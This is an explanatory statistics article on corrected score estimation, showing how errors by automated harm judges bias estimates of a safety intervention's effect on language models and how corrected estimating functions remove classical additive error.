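# Corrected score estimation of a safety intervention's effect when automated judges measure harm with error

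## Safety interventions, harm judges and measurement error

Corrected score estimation is a statistical method for getting unbiased estimates from data with measurement error. Medical statisticians use it when a laboratory test gives only a noisy reading of what they want to measure. Developers of language models have a similar problem when they change a model to make it safer and then use an automated judge to score its outputs for harm, because the judge makes mistakes. The design of the comparison and the kind of mistakes the judge makes determine whether the estimated benefit of the change is distorted and whether a corrected score can remove the distortion.

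### The usual comparison

A safety intervention is a change that a developer makes to a model or its deployment to reduce harm, such as extra training, a filter, or a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message). The variable T is 1 for the variant with the intervention and 0 for the variant without it. A harm judge is a language model or trained classifier that scores or labels another model's outputs for harmfulness. In a typical study, a developer sends the same prompts to both variants, runs the judge on every output, and compares the two harm rates.

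Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares the model's responses to the same harmful requests with no system prompt and with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product. The requests covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. The share of harmless responses was 94.67% without the system prompt and 99.53% with it, so the harm rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, an estimated effect of 4.86 percentage points.

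The design works for any change that a developer can switch on and off. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, applied it to "thinking", a mode in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They kept the weights of the open Qwen3 models fixed and switched the mode on and off. With thinking on, the share of final answers that their judge marked unsafe rose at all four model sizes, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

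A comparison meant to test one difference can easily include a second. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 5 gives harmless rates of 96.34% without a system prompt and 98.54% on claude.ai. The first figure pools runs with thinking on and off, while the second comes only from runs with thinking on, so the 2.2-point gap mixes the effects of the system prompt and the thinking mode. Fable 5.1 always runs with thinking on, so its comparison does not have this problem. Missing answers can also affect a comparison. Some Qwen3 runs ended without a final answer, which Latif and colleagues did not count as a refusal. When they kept only prompts with an answer in both modes, the increase for the 4-billion-parameter model went from 2.5 points to 3.2.

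A judge may return a verdict or a score. A verdict, V, is 1 if the judge calls the response harmful and 0 if not. A judge score, W, is either a grade or a number between 0 and 1, which is sometimes a probability of harm. Latif and colleagues used verdicts to measure harm rates. For training, they wanted a finer signal and had a judge grade each response from 1 (a refusal, or nothing of substance) to 5 (complete fulfilment of the harmful request). An analyst can always turn a number between 0 and 1 into a verdict by picking a cut-off. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges against human labels, counted a response as judge-positive when the StrongREJECT judge scored it above 0.5.

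Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, treats the judge model and prompt as one configuration and finds that rewording the prompt alone changes the measured harm rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in older cards, because graders, policies and datasets change over time. Both variants in a comparison therefore need the same judge with the same instructions.

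Researchers use automated judges mostly because having people label every output is too expensive. The *Coin Flip* audit used 6,642 human labels, 2,370 from the researchers and the rest from workers on a labelling platform who had passed a ten-question quiz. That is a large number for the field, but one attack in the audit makes up to 10,000 attempts at a single request. The researchers therefore labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, which leaves out any harm that StrongREJECT missed. Automated labelling costs far less. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, a study of how users react when a model refuses them, puts the price at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. A common compromise is to have people label a small set of outputs that the judge also labels, called a calibration set, and use it to estimate the judge's errors.

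### Potential outcomes and confounding

To say what "the effect of the intervention" means, statisticians use potential outcomes. Write H for the true harmfulness of an output: the severity that a careful human standard would assign to it. For a given prompt, H(1) is the harmfulness of the output that the model would produce with the intervention, and H(0) is the harmfulness of the output it would produce without. The effect on that prompt is H(1) − H(0), and the average effect is

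E[H(1) − H(0)],

where E is the average over prompts, and also over the chance variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. If the human standard gives a yes-or-no label Z in place of a severity, the average effect becomes E[Z(1) − Z(0)], which is just the difference between two harm rates.

In medicine, researchers can observe only one of a patient's two potential outcomes, because the patient either took the drug or did not. With a language model, the developer can send the same prompt to both variants and look at an output from each. The topic, language and difficulty of the request are then identical for both variants and cannot explain a difference between the outputs. If the developer instead randomly assigns each user to one variant, the two groups of prompts are alike on average, though no single prompt appears in both.

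Even when both models answer the same prompts, the average effect is specific to those prompts and may not hold for others. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For one of its jailbreak tests, attacker models wrote prompts with instructions to defeat past GPT models, so the lower scores of those older models are expected, as OpenAI notes. A comparison on such prompts can be fair and still overstate how much better the new model does on ordinary requests.

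Comparisons based on logged conversations can be confounded. Suppose a company uses its system prompt in a consumer app but not in its API, and an analyst compares harm rates in the two logs. Suppose the system prompt has no effect, so in both places the model gives a harmful answer to 20% of risky prompts and 1% of ordinary ones. If 30% of the API traffic is risky but only 5% of the app traffic is, the logs will show harm rates of 6.7% for the API and just under 2% for the app. The gap comes entirely from the difference in prompts. The riskiness of the prompt is a confounder because it influences both which variant handles a conversation and how harmful the result is.

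Confounding matters even more when the harmful output is the suspected cause. A researcher may want to know how a harmful answer affects a later outcome Y, such as whether the user leaves or comes back. The potential outcomes are now those of Y, where Y(h) is what would happen if the output had harmfulness h, and nobody assigns h at random. Kireyev's study has this structure, with refusal as the cause and the user's next message as the outcome. Models refuse risky prompts more often, and people who send risky prompts may be unusually persistent or unusually quick to give up. A randomized test would remove this confounding, but the company would have to deliberately answer risky requests that it would otherwise refuse. Platforms that rent a model through a fixed interface cannot run the test because they don't control when the model refuses.

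So analysts of logs adjust for prompt features, L, which are measured properties of the prompt such as its harm category. Richardson, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Confounding and Continuous Exposure Measurement Error Using Corrected Score Functions*, list the standard conditions for this to work:

- Causal consistency: the outcome that the researcher observes is the potential outcome for the exposure that actually occurred.
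- Conditional exchangeability: among prompts with the same L, the exposure is unrelated to the potential outcomes, so nothing outside L drives both.
- Positivity: every level of the exposure under study can occur at every value of L.

Kireyev gets close to exchangeability by using the randomness in a model's sampling. The same model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with near-identical prompts, and within a cluster of such prompts, refusal is mostly due to chance. The argument still fails if L, the numerical summary of the prompt, omits something relevant. For example, a phrase that marks a jailbreak attempt could change the model's answer and also indicate a determined user, and L might not capture it.

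### Kinds of judge error

The judge's error on an output is e = W − H, so it depends on the human standard used to set H, and standards differ. The labellers in the *Coin Flip* audit used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. They rated the model's willingness to comply, not the quality of its help, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. A standard based on usable assistance would give that code a lower H, which would change the error for the same judge score.

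Corrected scores deal with classical additive error. The judge's score is W = H + e, where the error e has mean zero and is independent of the true value H, the prompt features L and the outcome Y. For example, a judge might score an output with a true severity of 40 on a 100-point scale as 35 on one run and 46 on another, but average 40 over many runs. The spread of its scores would be the same for outputs about fraud and explosives, and at severities of 40 and 80. Richardson and colleagues assume error of this form in measurements of immune response from a vaccine trial, and also assume that it is normally distributed with a known variance.

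Error can also depend on prompt content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the example of subtle propaganda, which may be much harder for a judge to detect than explicit violence. A judge with that weakness scores propaganda too low and violence about right, so its mean error differs between harm categories, and averaging repeated runs of the judge will not remove the error. If the weakness is equally strong for both variants, though, the error still does not depend on T among responses with the same true severity and harm category.

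Measurement error is differential when its distribution differs between the groups under comparison, or depends on the outcome, even at the same true value. The Fable 5.1 system card shows how this might happen. Without the system prompt, the model would often refuse an explicit request about illegal drugs and then give safety advice with procedural detail. Anthropic's grading, which it describes as deliberately conservative, flagged many such replies even when they actively discouraged drug use. The claude.ai system prompt made the pattern much rarer. If a human standard counted these replies as harmless, the grading would produce more false positives for the variant without the system prompt, because that variant writes more of them. The estimated effect would drop from 4.86 points to about 2.2 if human reviewers cleared half of the flagged replies from that variant and none from the other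 (these proportions are invented for illustration).

A judge's error can depend on the outcome, Y. If a judge reads a whole conversation before scoring one answer in it, an angry follow-up from the user may raise the score, making the error depend on Y. Kireyev's judge labels only the model's first response, which rules out this source of dependence.

Yes-or-no verdicts need separate treatment because their errors cannot be classical. The error V − Z can only be 0 or −1 when an output is harmful (Z = 1), and only 0 or +1 when it is harmless (Z = 0), so it averages zero at both true values only if the judge never errs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore describe a yes-or-no judge by two rates. For harm labels, these are sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs the judge labels correctly, and specificity, the share of harmless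 outputs it labels correctly. A short grading scale has a milder version of the same problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge can only err upward when the true score is 1 and downward when it is 5.

### Estimating functions

Corrected score estimation starts from an estimating function, which is a function of the data and an unknown parameter. The estimate is the parameter value at which this function averages zero over the sample. Statisticians also call the function a "score", which is unrelated to the score that a judge gives.

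The sample mean is the simplest case. To estimate the average harmfulness μ of a model's outputs, take the function H − μ and set its average to zero:

(1/n) Σ (Hᵢ − μ) = 0, which gives μ̂ = (1/n) Σ Hᵢ.

If four outputs have severities 1, 1, 2 and 4, their differences from μ = 2 are −1, −1, 0 and 2. These sum to zero, so the estimate is 2, which is the mean severity. The estimate is reliable in large samples because the function H − μ is unbiased, meaning that E[H − μ] = 0 when μ is the true average. Comparing two variants requires two such functions, T(H − μ₁) and (1 − T)(H − μ₀), and the estimated effect is μ̂₁ − μ̂₀. Regression slopes and the weighted estimators used in causal inference are calculated in the same way from longer functions.

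If an analyst uses the judge's measurement W in place of true harm H, the average of the estimating function may not be zero at the true parameter value. A corrected score is a function of the error-prone data whose expected value, given the true data, equals the function the analyst would have used without measurement error.

Which quantities need such a replacement may depend on the role harmfulness plays in the analysis. Harmfulness is the outcome when a developer asks how much an intervention reduces it, and the exposure when a researcher asks how a harmful answer affects the user. The same judge error may do more damage in one role than in the other. The correction also assumes that judge errors have the classical additive form, which may not hold for real judges.

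## When independent judge error biases an estimate

If a judge's errors are classical and independent of which variant produced the output, they can leave an estimate unbiased, distort its size, or produce an apparent effect where none exists, depending on how the analyst uses the score. For example, suppose the errors have variance 0.5 and the outputs' true severities have variance 1. The scores then have variance 1.5, and their reliability (true variance divided by measured variance) is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

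### The score as the outcome

A developer who wants to know how much an intervention lowers average severity compares the mean judge scores of the two variants. That difference has two parts:

E[W | T = 1] − E[W | T = 0] = (E[H | T = 1] − E[H | T = 0]) + (E[e | T = 1] − E[e | T = 0]).

The second part is zero, so the difference between the mean scores is correct on average. It would also be zero if the judge scored every output five points too high, because the extra five points cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other.

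The noise still makes the estimate less precise. *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* shows that in a two-arm trial the error variance adds to the residual variance, so a trial of a given size misses real effects more often. With the judge above, the developer needs 50% more outputs from each variant to match the precision that perfect scores would give.

Judge error increases the number of prompts needed by a larger factor when both variants answer the same prompts and the developer averages the difference on each prompt. A prompt that draws a severe answer from one variant tends to draw one from the other, so subtraction removes the variation in severity that they share. If the true severities of paired outputs have a correlation of 0.8, their differences have a variance of 0.4. The two judge errors are independent and do not cancel, so they add 1.0, which raises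 the variance to 1.4. The developer then needs 3.5 times as many prompts as with perfect scores. Pairing is still worthwhile because the variance for unpaired outputs would be 3.

Averaging several runs of the judge reduces noise only if its errors change from run to run. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that generates test conversations and has a judge score each one from 1 to 10 for a chosen behaviour. When 50 transcripts were judged five times each, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. Averaging would do little for Sonnet 4, because it would repeat any error on a transcript in nearly every run.

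### A score cut at a threshold

Bloom can report the average score, but its main measure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Safety researchers often prefer a rate like this because it counts serious cases. Unlike a difference in means, a difference in such rates is biased even when the judge's error is classical.

Suppose severity follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Its mean is 0 without the intervention and −0.5 with it, and an output counts as harmful if its severity is above 1. The true harm rates are then 15.9% and 6.7%. The judge's scores have the same means but a standard deviation of √1.5, so the measured rates are

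P(W > 1 | T = 0) = 1 − Φ(1/√1.5) = 20.7%

P(W > 1 | T = 1) = 1 − Φ(1.5/√1.5) = 11.0%,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The intervention really removes 58% of harmful outputs, but the judge's figures show a reduction of 47%.

Both rates rise because more outputs lie just below the cut-off than just above it. Out of 1,000 outputs without the intervention, the judge misses 43 of the 159 harmful ones and wrongly flags 91 of the 841 harmless ones. With the intervention, it misses 20 of 67 and wrongly flags 63 of 933.

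In this example, judge error shrinks the relative reduction but slightly increases the absolute reduction, from 9.2 percentage points to 9.7. The direction of the bias in the absolute reduction depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 2, which few outputs reach, the true reduction is 1.7 points and the measured one 3.1. At −0.25, halfway between the two means, the true reduction is 19.7 points and the measured one 16.2.

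Thresholding the score can also make the error differential, meaning that the judge's error rates differ between variants. The errors in W have the same distribution for both variants, but after thresholding, the judge catches 73% of harmful outputs without the intervention and 70% with it. It wrongly flags 10.8% of harmless outputs without the intervention and 6.8% with it, because the safer variant's harmless outputs tend to lie further below the threshold. van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, describe the same problem in epidemiology, where researchers often sort a noisy continuous exposure into categories. Any correction that assumes the same sensitivity and specificity for both variants will be somewhat inaccurate for a thresholded score.

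Gupta and colleagues checked their judges against 40 transcripts they had labelled by hand. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and agreed with the human labels most consistently in the ranges 1–3 and 7–10. The researchers argue that accuracy at the extremes matters most because they use thresholds. This is reasonable if few transcripts score in the middle. But if the judge gives a 6 where a person would give a 7, the measured rate changes, whereas a 9 in place of a 10 does not change it.

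### The score as the exposure

Now suppose a researcher wants to know how the harmfulness of an answer affects a later outcome Y, such as the number of messages the user goes on to send. Let Y = α + βH + u, where u is unrelated to both H and the judge's error. A regression of Y on the judge score has the slope

Cov(Y, W)/Var(W) = β Var(H)/(Var(H) + Var(e)) = λβ,

where λ is the reliability. This shrinkage toward zero is known as attenuation. With a reliability of 0.67, a true loss of three messages per unit of severity would look like a loss of two. High scores are partly the result of upward errors, so two groups of outputs whose scores differ by one unit differ by only about 0.67 units in true severity.

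*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates this with simulated data in which the true slope is 0.50. The estimated slope was 0.49 with an error-free predictor and 0.29 after adding random noise to the predictor. Raising every value of the predictor by one unit left the estimate at 0.49.

Collecting more data does not remove attenuation and only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong slope, as van Smeden and colleagues explain. If the true slope is zero, however, attenuation leaves it at zero. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* notes that with classical error in a single exposure, the usual test for an effect remains valid but has less power.

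Adjusting for prompt features makes attenuation worse. Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, give the factor that applies once a regression includes accurately measured covariates. Written for prompt features L, it is

λ_L = Var(H | L)/(Var(H | L) + Var(e)),

where Var(H | L) is the variance in severity that L leaves unexplained. If harm category and other features explain half the variance in severity, the factor is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and the loss of three messages now looks like 1.5. The features account for some of the real variation in severity but none of the noise. A researcher who leaves them out to limit attenuation risks confounding instead, which is why Richardson and colleagues correct for both problems together. The error also spills over into the coefficients of covariates that are correlated with severity, as Thurow (2025), in *Characterizing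 Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel*, notes in a study of survey reports of earnings.

The right correction also depends on the units. Analysts often rescale a score to have a standard deviation of 1 and want the effect of one standard deviation of true severity. Jerzak and Jessee show that, without covariates, the slope is then multiplied by the square root of the reliability, here 0.82. An analyst who divided by the reliability itself, 0.67, would overstate the effect by about 22%.

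Economists and social scientists already use scores from language models as predictors. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interview quality, checked for attenuation with simulation-extrapolation, which adds noise to the scores, tracks how the estimates change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. In this check, relevance to the research question remained by far the most important predictor, though some other characteristics lost statistical significance.

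*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) estimated a reliability of 0.88 from the disagreement between two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, that scored the same occupations. Using one model's scores as an instrument for the other's raised the coefficient in a wage regression from 0.080 to 0.100. This increase is weak evidence that the errors are classical, though the paper treats it as direct evidence. Correcting for a reliability of 0.88 would raise the coefficient only to 0.091. The true reliability could also be lower, because errors that both models share do not show up in their disagreement.

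### The score as an adjustment variable

A judge can also score prompts for risk, and an analyst of logged conversations may adjust for that score to remove confounding. Let L be the true risk of a prompt and L* = L + e the judge's score for it. Suppose severity rises by γ for each unit of true risk, and the average risk of the prompts that reach the two variants differs by δ. Without adjustment, the comparison has a bias of γδ. In a linear regression that adjusts for L*, the remaining bias is

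(1 − λ)γδ,

where λ is the reliability of the risk score among prompts sent to the same variant.

Suppose the intervention has no effect, but the variant without it receives prompts that are one unit riskier, and each unit of risk adds six points to severity. The raw comparison shows an apparent benefit of six points. Adjusting for a risk score with a reliability of 0.67 still leaves an apparent benefit of two points.

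Noise in a confounder is more dangerous than noise in the exposure, because a true effect of zero no longer gives an estimate near zero. A larger sample makes the false benefit look more certain. The bias can also go the other way. If the safer variant had received the riskier prompts, the same noise would have hidden part of a real benefit. The tests for an effect in *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) remain valid when continuous confounders have classical error.

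The problem disappears if both variants answer the same prompts or if the developer assigns prompts at random, because δ is then zero apart from chance. It also disappears if the developer uses the judge's score to route traffic, for example by sending higher-scoring prompts to the safer variant more often. The score then determines each variant's chance of answering, so the analyst should adjust for the score, including its errors.

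### Why a yes-or-no verdict cannot have classical error

So far the judge's output has been a number with classical error. Verdicts cannot meet that assumption, because they can err only downward on harmful outputs and only upward on harmless ones. With Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the average errors are

E[V − Z | Z = 1] = −(1 − Se)

E[V − Z | Z = 0] = 1 − Sp.

If the error were independent of the true label, these two averages would be equal, which is possible only if both are zero. Yanagi (2018), in *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment*, gives the covariance between the error and the truth. If p is the true harm rate and J is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), it is

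Cov(V − Z, Z) = −(1 − J)p(1 − p).

When a judge labels outputs as harmful or not, the covariance between its error and the true label is negative for every imperfect judge, as long as some outputs are harmful and some are not. The error also depends on the true label when a judge sorts outputs into several harm categories. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) points out that a wrong label always takes one away from the true category's count and adds one to another's.

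*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes yes-or-no judging as a "classical measurement-error problem". It uses "classical" loosely to mean that the problem is familiar in statistics, not that the errors are independent of the truth.

Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on harm with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity for both variants, whose true harm rates are 10% and 5%. The measured rates are 12.5% and 8.75%, so a reduction of 5 percentage points is measured as 3.75. Classical error in a numerical score would have left the difference in means unbiased. *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (2019) gives the general result that misclassifying a yes-or-no outcome at the same rates in both groups biases the total effect toward zero.

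If the verdict is the exposure, the usual correction for attenuation fails. With the same judge and a true harm rate of 10%, the variance of the true labels divided by the variance of the verdicts is 0.82, and the correction would treat this ratio as the reliability. But the slope of Y on the verdict is 0.62 times the true slope, so dividing it by 0.82 recovers only 75% of the effect. *Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference* (2026), which develops a diagnostic for classical error in regressions, warns against applying that diagnostic to a yes-or-no treatment recorded with error.

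### Matching the correction to the comparison

Richardson and colleagues' estimators correct for noise in a continuous exposure and assume that the outcome and covariates are measured without error. *Nonparametric Estimation of the Continuous Treatment Effect with Measurement Error* (2022) also addresses a continuous exposure with classical error, without assuming a particular shape for the exposure's effect. These methods suit a study of how harmful answers affect users, provided the judge's score is numerical and its errors are classical.

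In most comparisons of model variants, by contrast, the exposure is the variant, which the developer knows exactly, and the judge measures the outcome. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and says that most papers on safety attacks and alignment do the same. It uses the majority verdict of nine runs of a judge. Voting can make errors rarer, but the remaining errors are still not classical. *ACTR* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, also calls the attack success rate a standard metric and uses one of OpenAI's GPT models to decide whether each response fulfils the malicious request.

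Some studies also report numerical scores. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which examines how fine-tuning weakens safety, reports an average safety score from one model and a rate of harmful verdicts from another. With classical error, the difference in average scores is unbiased, though it takes enough outputs to overcome the noise. The verdict rates need a correction based on sensitivity and specificity. The R package *ipwErrorY* applies such methods to causal studies, estimating average treatment effects when a yes-or-no outcome contains errors.

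## How a corrected score removes additive error

A researcher studying how harmful answers affect users wants the slope of the outcome Y on true harmfulness H but has only the judge score W. A corrected score can recover this slope without estimating H for each output. It changes the estimating function so that the judge's errors cancel on average, and in the simplest cases the correction requires only the variance of those errors, σ².

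### The defining property

In symbols, let Ψ₀(Y, L, H; θ) be the estimating function for error-free data, with unknown parameters θ. The corrected score Ψ_CS then satisfies

E[Ψ_CS(Y, L, W; θ) | Y, L, H] = Ψ₀(Y, L, H; θ).

The expectation is over the judge's error alone. If the judge scored the same output many times with a new error each time, the corrected scores would vary, but their average would equal Ψ₀ at the true severity.

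This property makes the estimate consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as the sample grows. At the true θ,

E[Ψ_CS] = E{E[Ψ_CS | Y, L, H]} = E[Ψ₀] = 0.

The first step uses the law of iterated expectations to get the overall average by averaging over the errors for each output and then over outputs. The second step uses the defining property of Ψ_CS, and the third holds because the original function was unbiased. In a large sample, the average of Ψ_CS is close to its expected value, so under standard regularity conditions it has a root near the true θ. The argument holds however severity varies across outputs, which is useful for harm data, where most outputs may be harmless and a few very severe.

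The method grew out of the problem of finding a function of a normal variable whose expected value equals a chosen function of its unknown mean. In *Unbiased Estimation of a Nonlinear Function of a Normal Mean* (1989), Stefanski worked out when such a function exists and applied the result to regressions with measurement error. He called the resulting functions unbiased scores. The current name comes from Nakamura's *Corrected score function for errors-in-variables models* (1990). In *A Regularization Corrected Score Method for Nonlinear Regression Models with Covariate Error*, Zucker, Gorfine and colleagues credit Nakamura with showing that the approach gives consistent estimates in normal, Poisson, gamma and inverse Gaussian regression.

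### Regression through the origin

Suppose Y = βH + u, where u has mean zero and is independent of both H and the judge's error. If H were known, least squares would use the function H(Y − βH), or HY − βH². Putting W in place of H gives WY − βW². The first term needs no correction, because the error averages zero whatever the value of Y, so E[WY | Y, H] = HY. This would fail if the error depended on Y. The second term is too large on average:

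E[W² | H] = H² + 2H·E[e] + E[e²] = H² + σ².

Errors in either direction add to the square. Subtracting σ² from W² removes the excess, so the corrected score is WY − β(W² − σ²). Setting its sum over n outputs to zero gives

β̂ = ΣWY / (ΣW² − nσ²).

Suppose 100 outputs have ΣW² = 150, ΣWY = 50 and σ² = 0.5. The naive slope is 50/150, or 0.33. Judge error contributes about 100 × 0.5 = 50 to ΣW², and subtracting it gives a corrected slope of 50/(150 − 50) = 0.50.

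In a regression with an intercept, the sums use deviations from the mean, and Stefanski notes that the estimate is then the one given by the usual correction for attenuation. *MEBoost* (2017), which presents a method for selecting among noisy predictors, writes the corrected score as the naive score plus a correction term. That term is βσ² in the example above.

The corrected slope is less precise than the naive one. With normal severities and errors, its confidence interval is at least 50% wider in this example. The corrected slope also depends on the assumed error variance, rising from 0.45 if σ² is taken to be 0.4 to 0.56 if it is taken to be 0.6. The estimate becomes erratic when error accounts for most of the variation in the scores. If ΣW² were 55, the correction would multiply the naive slope by 11, and if ΣW² were below 50, the corrected slope would have the wrong sign.

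### Adding imaginary error

A square is easy to correct, but other functions are harder. Novick (2000), in *Parametric Modeling in the Presence of Measurement Error*, notes that Nakamura solved special cases but gave no general solution. Novick and Stefanski (2002), in *Corrected Score Estimation via Complex Variable Simulation Extrapolation*, then gave a method that works for a wide class of estimating functions when the judge's errors are normal with a known variance. The researcher draws a second error from the same distribution as the judge's error, multiplies it by i, the square root of −1, and adds the result to W.

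Let V be a normal variable with mean zero and variance σ², independent of everything else. Then

(W + iV)² = W² − V² + 2iWV.

V² has a minus sign because i² = −1. The real part is W² − V², and averaging it over V gives W² − σ², the same correction as before. For the cube,

(W + iV)³ = W³ − 3WV² + i(3W²V − V³),

and the real part averages W³ − 3σ²W. A numerical check confirms that this is right. For an output with a true severity of 2 and σ² = 0.5, W³ averages 2³ + 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 11. Subtracting 1.5W, which averages 3, leaves 8, the cube of the true severity. Higher powers matter when the effect of harmfulness is curved. Fitting a quadratic regression, for example, requires corrected versions of every power up to H⁴.

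Woolsey and Huang (2025), in *Debiased inference in error-in-variable problems with non-Gaussian measurement error*, give a short proof that the method works for every power. The total error, C = e + iV, is a random point in a plane, with e as its horizontal coordinate and V as its vertical one. Both are normal with the same variance, so the cloud of possible points is circular, and rotating it by any angle leaves its distribution unchanged. But rotating C by an angle t rotates Cᵏ by kt. The average of Cᵏ must therefore stay the same under every rotation, and zero is the only number that does. Now expand any suitable function f around the true severity:

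f(W + iV) = f(H + C) = f(H) + f′(H)C + f″(H)C²/2 + …

Every term after the first averages zero, which leaves f(H).

The expansion is valid only if f is "entire", meaning that its Taylor series converges to it everywhere in the complex plane. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are entire functions.

In practice, a computer can do the averaging by simulation:

1. Write down the estimating function Ψ₀ for error-free data, and obtain σ².
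2. For each output, draw B random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ².
3. Multiply each draw by i, add it to the output's judge score, and evaluate Ψ₀ at the resulting complex number.
4. Keep the real part, and average it over the B draws.
5. Sum these averages over all outputs, and find the θ that makes the sum zero, using the same draws throughout the search.

Richardson and colleagues note that the simulated function approaches the exact corrected score as B grows, and that any B of at least 1 gives a legitimate estimator. Using few draws only adds noise. In the example with 100 outputs, a single draw per output would replace nσ² = 50 with a random total whose standard deviation is about 7, so the slope would typically fall between 0.47 and 0.54. With 100 draws per output, the slope would nearly always round to 0.49, 0.50 or 0.51.

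The proof requires normal errors, because otherwise the cloud is not circular. Linear regression is an exception because it involves no power of H above H², and W² − σ² is right for any mean-zero error with variance σ². For cubes, Woolsey and Huang show that skewed errors require also subtracting the average of e³. Judges that score on a bounded scale may well have skewed errors near its ends.

Woolsey and Huang also propose replacing the random V with the constant σ. This cancels the first two error terms in the expansion for any error distribution with a known mean and variance, and it needs no simulation. They also use tessarines, numbers with one real and three other components, to cancel the first four terms where a solution exists. These methods usually reduce the bias but don't eliminate it.

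### Models with a closed form, and logistic regression

For some models the average over V has an exact formula, so the researcher can skip the simulation. Richardson and colleagues list normal linear regression and two models with a log link, Poisson and gamma regression. The formulas for the log-link models use the fact that, with normal errors,

E[exp(β₁W) | H] = exp(β₁H + β₁²σ²/2).

| Model for Y | Possible outcome | Corrected score for the slope β₁ |
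|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean β₀ + β₁H | Satisfaction rating | W(Y − β₀ − β₁W) + β₁σ² |
| Poisson, mean exp(β₀ + β₁H) | Number of later messages | WY − (W − β₁σ²) exp(β₀ + β₁W − β₁²σ²/2) |
| Gamma, mean exp(β₀ + β₁H) | Time until the user returns | (W + β₁σ²)Y exp(−β₀ − β₁W − β₁²σ²/2) − W |

Stefanski's general rule is that a formula is easy to find when H enters the score only through powers, exponentials and their products. The equations may have more than one solution, but he reports that in moderate to large samples, a standard root-finding routine started from the naive estimate nearly always reaches the right one.

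Corrected scores also give up some precision in exchange for not modelling the distribution of H. Stefanski compared the Poisson version with the best estimator possible under the same conditions, for a slope of 0.5 and severities with variance 1. The corrected score was 96% efficient when the error variance was 0.125, 86% at 0.5 and 71% at 1. At 86% efficiency, the researcher needs about 16% more outputs for the same precision.

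Most researchers would choose logistic regression for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the user leaves, but no corrected score exists for that model when the errors are normal. Stefanski proved that, with normal errors, a function of W can have the required expected value only if the target function is entire. The logistic probability curve, F(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), is not entire because its denominator is zero at t = iπ, where exp(−t) equals −1.

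The simulation method still produces an estimate for logistic regression. According to Woolsey and Huang, Novick and Stefanski argue that its bias is small at the error variances common in applications. This is plausible because, with a slope of 1 and σ² = 0.5, a draw of V would have to be about 4.4 standard deviations from zero to reach π.

Other researchers have changed the problem or accepted an approximate answer. *A note on corrected-score estimation* (Buzas and Stefanski, 1996) extends the method to logistic regression for rare events, where F is close to an exponential. Stefanski's approximation, which subtracts σ²/2 times the second derivative of Ψ₀ with respect to the exposure, works for small errors of any distribution. Zucker and colleagues treat the defining property as an equation for an unknown function and solve it approximately, with a penalty that keeps the solution stable.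 Their estimate is slightly biased, but the method allows the error to depend on the true value, the covariates and the outcome. For a harm judge, the researcher would need a calibration set large enough to model that dependence.

Logistic regression does not pose this difficulty when the exposure is a category. Akazawa, Kinukawa and Nakamura proved in *A Note on the Corrected Score Function Adjusting for Misclassification* (1998) that a corrected score always exists for misclassified categories in models with independent observations. The defining property then becomes a set of linear equations, one for each true category, but these can be hard to solve reliably. When Zucker and colleagues cut a continuous variable into categories, the equations tended to be unstable with as few as six categories. A judge that often confuses neighbouring grades on a ten-point scale could cause the same problem.

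### When the judge score is the outcome

A developer comparing two model variants would regress severity on accurately known variables X, such as the variant T and the prompt features L, using the function X(H − Xβ). With the judge score in place of H,

E[X(W − Xβ) | X, H] = X(H − Xβ),

because W averages H at every value of X. The ordinary score is already a corrected score. The same is true whenever the outcome enters the estimating function linearly, including in a regression with a log link. This is the general reason why classical error leaves a difference in mean scores unbiased. The developer does not need to know σ², and the errors do not have to be normal.

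The result applies to averages but not to variances, which involve H². Richardson and colleagues use both facts when they model how an error-prone exposure depends on covariates. Ordinary least squares gives consistent coefficients, but the residual variance includes the error variance, so they subtract the error variance from it.

The result also does not cover harm rates based on a threshold. To estimate the share of outputs whose severity exceeds a cut-off c, the developer would average the step function 1(H > c), which is 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it. The imaginary-error method cannot evaluate this function, because complex numbers have no order, so "W + iV > c" has no meaning. A Taylor series does not help either. Every derivative is zero at any severity above c, so a series around that point equals 1 everywhere, even below the cut-off, where the function is 0.

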